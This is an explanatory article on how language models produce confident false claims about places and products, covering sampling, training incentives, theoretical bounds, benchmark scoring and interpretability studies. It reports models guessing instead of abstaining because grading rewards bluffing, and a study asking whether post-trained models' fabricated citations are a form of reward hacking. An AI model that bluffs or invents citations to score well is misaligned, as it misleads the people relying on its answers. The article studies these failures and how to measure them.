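# Factual hallucination in fluent AI-written prose: how false claims about places and products arise, escape readers, and are checked and measured

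## What counts as a factual hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false statement of fact that a language model presents without any sign of doubt. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people now use them to write web copy, travel articles and product descriptions. Much of this prose is accurate, but an occasional name, date, distance or specification is wrong and looks just like the correct ones around it. For instance, one AI-written travel article recommended hot springs in Tasmania that do not exist.

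This section is for editors, who must decide which statements in a finished text can stand, and evaluators, who must decide how far to rely on a model, usually by asking it many questions and counting the failures. Both need a definition of factual hallucination firm enough to apply to a single sentence, and such a definition requires some idea of how the sentence was produced.

### How a language model writes

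A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

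The picking step is called sampling. The simplest rule takes the most probable token every time. More often the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If u(w) is the model's raw score for token w, and T is the temperature, then

P(w) = exp(u(w)/T) / Σ exp(u(v)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens v.

A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely words. If the textbook's figures hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 "all" rises to about 0.58 and "that" drops to about 0.02. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. No step in the procedure compares a statement with the world, and the name of a river is chosen in the same way as the word "the".

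The scores come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge amount of text, and its parameters, or internal numbers, are adjusted to make the token that came next more probable. The model gets only examples of fluent language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled as true or false.

Developers then put the model through post-training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes its two usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to answer requests rather than just continue text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model to produce responses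 that the second model scores highly. Developers can also use automated ratings, for example from a program that checks an answer against a known solution.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish models that rely on what they learned in training from models with tools such as a search engine. Such tools allow retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and adds them to the text that the model continues. If a fetched page names the right river, the model is far more likely to name it too. Retrieval reduces errors substantially but does not eliminate them. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, note that even with perfect retrieval a model may misinterpret the facts it receives, or fail to resolve a conflict between them and what it learned earlier.

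### One wrong detail in a good sentence

The following two sentences are invented, and so are the town and the kettle.

> This example is invented: "Ostlebridge, a market town on the River Carrow, draws visitors to its covered market, which opened in 1871 and still trades on Thursdays and Saturdays."

> Invented example: "The Tolwick K20 kettle holds 1.7 litres, switches itself off when the water boils and comes with a five-year guarantee."

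Suppose the river at Ostlebridge is really the Wenn, the maker guarantees the kettle for two years rather than five, and everything else is true. Both sentences are grammatical, their tone suits a guidebook and a catalogue, and every detail is one that a visitor or buyer might want. Even the false details fit, since a river's name appears where one is expected and five years is an ordinary length for a guarantee. A careful reader could not detect either error from the sentence alone.

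Each sentence also contains several atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. The Ostlebridge sentence has at least five: that it is a market town, that it stands on the Carrow, that its covered market draws visitors, that the market opened in 1871, and that the market trades on those two days. Four of these are true. An editor who confirms the opening date still doesn't know whether the town stands on the Carrow.

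Huang and colleagues sort false details into types that help with checking. In an entity error, the response names the wrong entity, meaning a particular named thing such as a town, a road or a product model. Their example is a response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. A relation error names the right things but gets the connection between them wrong, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved earlier designs. An outright fabrication makes something up, as in a response claiming that the Eiffel Tower's construction drove the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to extinction. A quick search for the name will often expose a fabrication, but it is much less useful for catching a relation error because every name in the sentence is real.

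### Confident, and false

A claim must be more than false to count as a hallucination. OpenAI describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and also as answers that a model gives confidently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for making confidence the test. Today's models are fluent by default, so nearly everything they write is plausible, and plausibility no longer separates hallucinations from other errors. A confident error is also more dangerous than a hesitant one because it gives the reader no cue to check it.

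Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whatever may be going on inside the model. A response can therefore count as confident even when the model is unsure. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a particular researcher's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had no settled answer, but each answer read as a plain statement of fact, and an editor normally sees only one.

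Expressed uncertainty therefore falls outside the definition. This includes abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, and hedged answers such as "I am not sure, but the guarantee may be five years." The hedged figure is still wrong, and an evaluator may well mark it wrong, but an editor can tell from the wording that it needs checking. Yona and colleagues treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider, provided that the model does not hedge every answer equally, because uniform hedging gives no information about any one answer. For the same reason, a permanent notice in the chat window that AI can make mistakes does not turn the kettle sentence into a hedged one.

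### Unfaithful, outdated or copied

A model's summary of a document can disagree with the document, with real-world facts, or with both. Researchers call agreement with the supplied text faithfulness and agreement with real-world facts factuality. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the source text places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary is unfaithful because it moves the origin to the "mountain ranges of central Africa".

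A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination developed largely at Meta, gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model is asked where they took place according to the document, and it answers Paris, which is true but is not what the document states. A faithful summary can also be false, as when a leaflet for the Tolwick kettle misprints the guarantee as five years and the summary repeats the error. Comparing a summary with its source therefore tests only faithfulness, and the facts must be checked separately.

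Many published hallucination rates measure only faithfulness to the input. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 evaluations in which people judged hallucinations, and faithfulness was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked the output against outside knowledge, and in eleven the reference was unclear. This is partly because 31 of the 64 evaluations concerned summarisation, where the source text is the natural reference. A low rate from a study that measures only faithfulness is weak evidence that a model will get the river at Ostlebridge right when it has no document to work from.

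The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Later authors have kept these labels but changed their meanings, so a figure for "extrinsic hallucination" is nearly useless without the definition used. The term originally described output that the source text could neither confirm nor contradict, and which might be true. Yona and colleagues use it for output that is false about the real world, while Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data.

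Outdated information needs separate treatment. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That was true when the data ended but false by the end of 2024, because Paris had held the Games that summer. Facts about places and products often go out of date, as when a ferry stops running or a maker cuts a guarantee from five years to two. An editor has to correct the sentence in any case, but the distinction matters more to an evaluator, because newer documents would fix this error and would not necessarily fix a tendency to invent.

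A model that retrieves web pages can also copy a falsehood accurately from one of them. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, confidently presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with this case as an example of AI hallucination, although the falsehood came from the page. Google similarly defended an inflated statistic about Gouda in a 2025 advertisement by saying that it came from the web. An editor who follows the link will find the claim there word for word and may wrongly take that as confirmation.

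Outdated and copied errors look the same as hallucinations in the text, so a checker needs evidence of where an error came from to tell them apart. A workable rule is to classify a false statement as outdated if the checker can show that it used to be true, and as copied if the checker can find it in a document that the model cited or received. A confident false statement that fits neither category counts as a hallucination.

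### Rival definitions and rival words

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

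Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should state the assumptions behind it. Each use, they argue, presupposes a reference world that settles what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Given these, each atomic claim is true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For Ostlebridge, the reference world might be the current official map, and the policy might be that the map overrides any travel site that disagrees. Choosing a map still takes judgement, as they accept, but stating the choice lets others see it.

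Bang and colleagues offer the most serious alternative. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and give factual error a separate name. By their definition, neither the Tokyo answer nor a falsehood that some part of the training data supports is a hallucination. They reasonably argue that truth about the world can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the input are, in principle, a fixed reference. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia, and they tested for missing knowledge by asking about things that do not exist. An editor working on a description of a kettle can consult the manual but not the training data, which is a strong practical reason to define hallucination against facts about the world.

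Researchers also disagree about whether the definition should depend on the model's inner state. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. If a model is uncertain but has learned to sound sure, they attribute the problem to bad incentives. Yona and colleagues count that model's false answer as a hallucination that honest wording could have prevented. However, Liu and colleagues' formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so it would count that answer too. Someone who has only the text must also judge by the claims alone, because they can't see the model's inner state.

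Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model computes probabilities without perceiving anything. Several authors prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that people produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. It fits better, but Kim and colleagues object that it implies missing or inaccessible knowledge, and they reserve it for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That term suits the Parisian tiger, but it suits the Ostlebridge sentence less well if the Carrow is a real river in the next valley, since the river itself would not be made up.

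## Why training leaves models ready to guess

A chatbot that has never seen the name of the river at Ostlebridge could say it does not know, but chatbots often name a river anyway. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a closed-end fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None declined to answer or asked for more context.

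Their article in *Nature* revises OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang released in September 2025. The argument is that pretraining leads a model to make errors about certain facts even if every sentence in its training text is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on OpenAI's paper, so its assumptions deserve as much attention as its conclusions.

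### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof concerns base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. It links writing statements to a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to sort come from the same source as the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

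Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise to reject it. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this rule sorts wrongly (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), and err is the probability that the model writes an error, then

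err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

When the rule wrongly accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. Each such falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so the model writes these falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear as sorting mistakes.

The rule can also reject true statements. Suppose rejected truths make up a third of real text. A calibrated model then places about a third of its probability on statements the rule rejects. Each rejected true statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, which is small. The rest of that third must fall on errors.

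The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. OpenAI expects δ to be small after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

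To apply the formula to an invented case, suppose a model has never seen the year a covered market opened and gives each of 100 plausible years a probability of 1/100. With 99 wrong years, the threshold is 1/99, so the rule rejects all 100 years. Its only mistake is rejecting the true year, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because no years are accepted, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/99, or just under 99%, and the model's actual error rate is 99%.

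The proof does not depend on the network's design or on models writing one token at a time. It also allows for base models that never err, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only repeats its error-free training text. Both are poor models of language, however, so δ in the formula is large for both.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where true and false statements are hard to tell apart. A model learns to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

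Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already studied such "arbitrary" facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that a calibrated model states falsehoods about them at a rate close to the singleton rate, the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once in the training data. The 2025 theorem extends this result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

Counting facts that appear only once draws on a method of Alan Turing's. If 200 of 1,000 statements about small towns each give a fact found in none of the others, the chance that the next statement contains a new fact is about 20%, because so many one-offs suggest that many facts are still missing. The singleton rate therefore estimates how much the model has not seen. The errors that the theorem describes fall on these unseen facts, rather than on the facts seen once, which a model could in principle memorise.

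The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost equal to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the lower bound on calibrated models' error rates by much.

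With sr for the singleton rate and N for the number of training statements, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of wrong answers available for the question that has fewest of them.

For the 200 facts in 1,000 statements, the short version of the result gives an error rate of at least 20% for a calibrated base model. The full formula gives no useful minimum, because at N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, far larger than 0.2. With the same proportion in 100 million statements, the third term drops to 0.015. If every question also has at least 364 wrong answers, as birthdays do, the second term is about 0.005, and the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%. If any question has only nine wrong answers, the second term, 2/m, is 0.22, and the formula again gives no useful minimum.

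The 1,000 here is N, the number of training statements, including repeats. If the training data instead contained 1,000 different facts, with 200 appearing once and 800 appearing five times each, it would hold 4,200 statements and the singleton rate would be under 5%.

The theorem also assumes that the training text is error-free, that each fact has a single wording, and that questions come up as often in use as they did in training. Real text contains mistakes and many wordings, which should only add errors. Another assumption is that each right answer is random and unrelated to anything else, and this one fits places and products least well. A town called Ostlebridge probably stands on a river, and its county narrows down which one. Most kettle guarantees run for one of a few common lengths. By guessing well on facts like these, a model can have a lower error rate than the bound, though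 its wrong guesses will also look sensible.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models, small enough to control, that pick each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records giving actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen only once went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the rise that a one-for-one relationship would give, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

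The researchers then gave extra weight to as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about things they had seen. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and six of the eight set-ups showed a clear reduction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small models and in larger ones after fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot count the singletons in a commercial chatbot's training data, so they cannot check the figure there.

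Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which fits the theory because texts repeat capitals constantly. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, don't fit it. Publishers, universities and authors also repeat the titles of books and articles, which should give references a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

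### When memory is short

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a theory of the effects of limited storage. They rule out missing knowledge as a cause by assuming that the model saw every true fact in training and may treat all other claims as false. The model must give each plausible claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Its only limit is memory, which they measure as the number of bits of information its parameters hold about the facts.

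Their theorem belongs to rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error a given amount of compression must cause. It applies when the facts are random and make up a tiny fraction of the plausible claims. The minimum memory per fact equals the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's scores on facts and its scores on false claims. Guo and Li then looked for the best scores a model can give with a fixed amount of memory under a logarithmic penalty, which grows steeply for confident mistakes.

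Exactly one arrangement is best. All the facts get the same high score. Most false claims get zero, but a fraction q of them get the same high score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

Suppose a catalogue lists 10,000 product codes of 13 digits each, out of ten trillion possible codes. A model with 10 bits of memory for each listed code will accept at least one in every 1,024 false codes, nearly ten billion in all, as confidently as the real ones. Each extra bit per code halves that minimum. Storing the list exactly would take about 31 bits per code.

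Forgetting some of the codes, or giving doubtful ones a middling score, would not be better, because a small memory can't hold enough detail to tell a real code from all its neighbours. A rough record still matches every real code, but also some false ones. Programmers knowingly accept the same trade-off in Bloom filters, compact lists that never miss a listed item but sometimes report an unlisted one as present.

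OpenAI's bound concerns errors about facts that are absent from training, which a model can avoid by abstaining, though it then becomes miscalibrated. In Guo and Li's setting, training includes every fact. Abstaining when confidence is low does not help there, because the model is as confident in some falsehoods as it is in the facts, so any cut-off that accepts the facts also accepts those falsehoods. With plain yes-or-no decisions, a model can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts or by using more memory.

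Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small networks on 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones, and the pattern of scores came within about 12% of the theoretical minimum. They also fine-tuned a small commercial-style model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 made-up identification numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and came within 14 to 22% of the minimum. When they put more weight on recalling the facts, more falsehoods also scored high.

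In these experiments, models judged claims one at a time. It is less clear how far the theorem applies to a model writing a paragraph, and nobody can directly measure how much memory a large model devotes to facts such as ferry timetables. Guo and Li argue that it may be much less than the model's size suggests, because language and reasoning also use that memory. Their account would fit the invented references, which concern facts that a model has probably seen but may not have stored exactly.

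### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the second half of OpenAI's argument is that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

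OpenAI found that nine of ten influential benchmarks graded this way. The exception, WildBench, rates answers out of 10, but under its instructions an "I don't know" could well score 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so a model that bluffs can be chosen even if no one at the company wants it to bluff.

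The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost k points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, this score must be zero at p = t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects.) With t = 0.75, a guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A guess that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score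 of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer GPT-5-mini often abstains, while the older o4-mini hardly ever does. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

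| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

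On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini in the 2025 comparison, although it is wrong almost three times as often. With a penalty of 3 points per error, GPT-5-mini would average −0.56 and o4-mini −2.01.

The later runs also show how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. When it was prompted to guess, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the guesses that replaced abstentions were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had originally chosen to give. So its abstentions were selective, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer.

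Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer watching the leaderboard would have a reason to leave the safeguard out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every error penalty they tried.

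That supports the claim about incentives. It also shows that stating the rule is not enough, because without the safeguard all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Kalai and colleagues changed prompts and scoring but not training, so the link between benchmark scores and a finished model's habits is still an inference, though a plausible one.

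### Is guessing built in?

Several writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI replies that this is true only of base models. A program that answered from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for writing a travel article.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination. In their version of Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and more data alone does not prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare among possible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption rules out patterns, so the result does not cover a calculator, which gets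 sums right that nobody has written down. For arbitrary facts, though, a model still has to repeat what it has seen or abstain to avoid hallucinating.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object to this explanation and blame the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They argue that a transformer has no basis for deciding when to abstain, because it must always produce a next token and its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world. In their view, better grading might make it guess less often but would leave the cause in place. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails. In their tests, it blocked every false answer.

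This objection is partly misdirected, because OpenAI says that hallucinations originate in pretraining and blames grading only for their persistence. A model can also produce "I don't know" like any other string of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this, but they regard it as one more learned pattern with no self-knowledge behind it. Whatever happens inside it, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions that it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that a model cannot tell when to abstain.

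The Oracle shows that an outside check works where someone has already compiled the facts, but it does not show that training cannot help. A theorem by Guo and Li gives Ackermann and Emanuilov some support, because it implies that certain falsehoods will pass any test based on the model's own confidence.

### Post-trained models and search

Neither pretraining theorem sets a minimum error rate for the chatbots people use. Post-training can make a model miscalibrated in a useful way, so it abstains more than its training text would suggest. OpenAI reprints a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. When δ, the miscalibration term, can be large, the bound no longer implies any particular error rate.

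Post-training can also increase fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

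This would be expected if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where the pressure to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Post-trained models may just be better at doing what the user asks, which in this case was to supply citations. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The models Naboulsi tested were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. A marketplace experiment on training from human feedback, discussed under product claims, bears on the same question.

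Search changes the situation more than post-training does. The singleton bound applies to a model that relies only on its training statements, and a retrieved page can add information they lack. Guo and Li likewise note that memory stops being the bottleneck when the model can look things up. The argument about grading still holds, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing. If no page names the river at Ostlebridge, the model must again either guess a plausible river or abstain.

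## How a false detail arises and grows while the model writes

Suppose a travel site asks a chatbot for an article about Ostlebridge, and the text so far reads "Ostlebridge, a market town on the River". A guidebook would name the river next, so the model gives nearly all of its probability to river names. It has much less information about which river is correct. With invented figures, the Carrow in the next valley might get 14%, the Wenn, which is correct, 11%, and dozens of other rivers the rest. The software must still pick a token, and with these probabilities it picks a wrong one 89% of the time, but readers can't tell from the finished sentence that the top choices were nearly tied.

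The model could have avoided the problem by writing "a riverside market town" or "I don't know". Researchers have begun to explain why models often write neither. They do this by examining and changing the numbers inside a model as it runs. Most of these experiments use short questions and fairly small models, so we have to infer how the findings apply to a travel article.

### The right kind of word

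Inside a model, each name becomes a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, a single formula turns the subject's numbers into something close to the answer's:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the list for the subject, ô is the predicted list for the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, call such relations linear. They score a relation by how much closer in direction ô is to the right answer's list than s is. The relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62.

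Lu and colleagues then asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often a model answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One answer placed the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. Models may answer so easily because a formula that works for landmarks in general will also produce something like a country for a landmark that does not exist.

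When the subjects were real, the models' wrong answers on linear relations were more often of the right kind, such as a company when the question asked for a maker. One model credited the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, to Nike, presumably because of the word "shoe". On less linear relations, the models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. The Nike error is harder to catch with a quick search. These results are correlations, and Lu and colleagues did not alter the models' internals to test the cause. The models also answered more accurately about real subjects on linear relations, so a country or a maker's name is not especially suspect when the subject is well known.

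### Recognising a name

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, processes an unfamiliar name. They studied features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the chatbot. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features led Claude to apologise and reply that it had no record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball", because features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" group.

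The researchers then changed the features directly. Raising the familiar-name features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism, because raising the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and the changes had to be unusually strong to have much effect.

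Recognising a name is also different from knowing a fact about it. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. By the same reasoning, a town often in the news for its football club may be familiar enough that the model gives a name for its river, even if the river's name never appeared in the training data.

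In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, one feature responded to "San Francisco" and another to "Anthon", a city the model did not recognise.

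They then asked the chat version of that model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while removing the feature from its weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

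The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information forward from earlier words, normally draw facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends this work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the researcher could still steer its response through the entity features. That a model recognizes an entity doesn't guarantee that the fact it has stored is right.

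More recent work complicates the picture of refusal as the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their test questions included some with no definite answer and some for which a necessary document was missing. Just before the first token of the reply, they measured

Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an abstention)

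A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But Δ was still zero or above for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block (the other main component of a model's layers). Only about 5% of the components in a typical model affected whether it answered or abstained. Components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and the later ones that favoured abstaining were often too weak to reverse their effect. Most of the unsupported answers remained even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

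In Anthropic's account, familiarity switches off a default refusal, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' account the push to answer builds first and the refusal comes too late. Both may be right, because the models differ and Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. Models also vary a good deal in how often they refuse. When *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models with questions about named people, some often declined to answer, while others wrote a confident biography every time.

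These studies examine replies to direct questions, where "I'm afraid I don't know" is a natural reply. Ordinary text rarely continues "on the River" with an admission of ignorance. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". A model halfway through a sentence about Ostlebridge is probably in a similar position, although post-training may still lead it to use vaguer wording earlier on.

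Not every hallucination can be traced to a simple circuit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined models that operate websites and sometimes refer to page elements that do not exist. Disrupting single components caused hallucinations, but of a different kind from those that occurred naturally, and no single component seemed to be responsible for the natural ones.

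### When a common association wins

Sometimes the model has seen the right fact in training, but a more common one displaces it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The link between the country and its leader outweighed the word "singer". Similarly, if guidebooks to the district mention the Carrow far more often than the Wenn, the words "market town" and the name of the county may make the model more likely to name the Carrow, even if its training data included a page that correctly named the Wenn.

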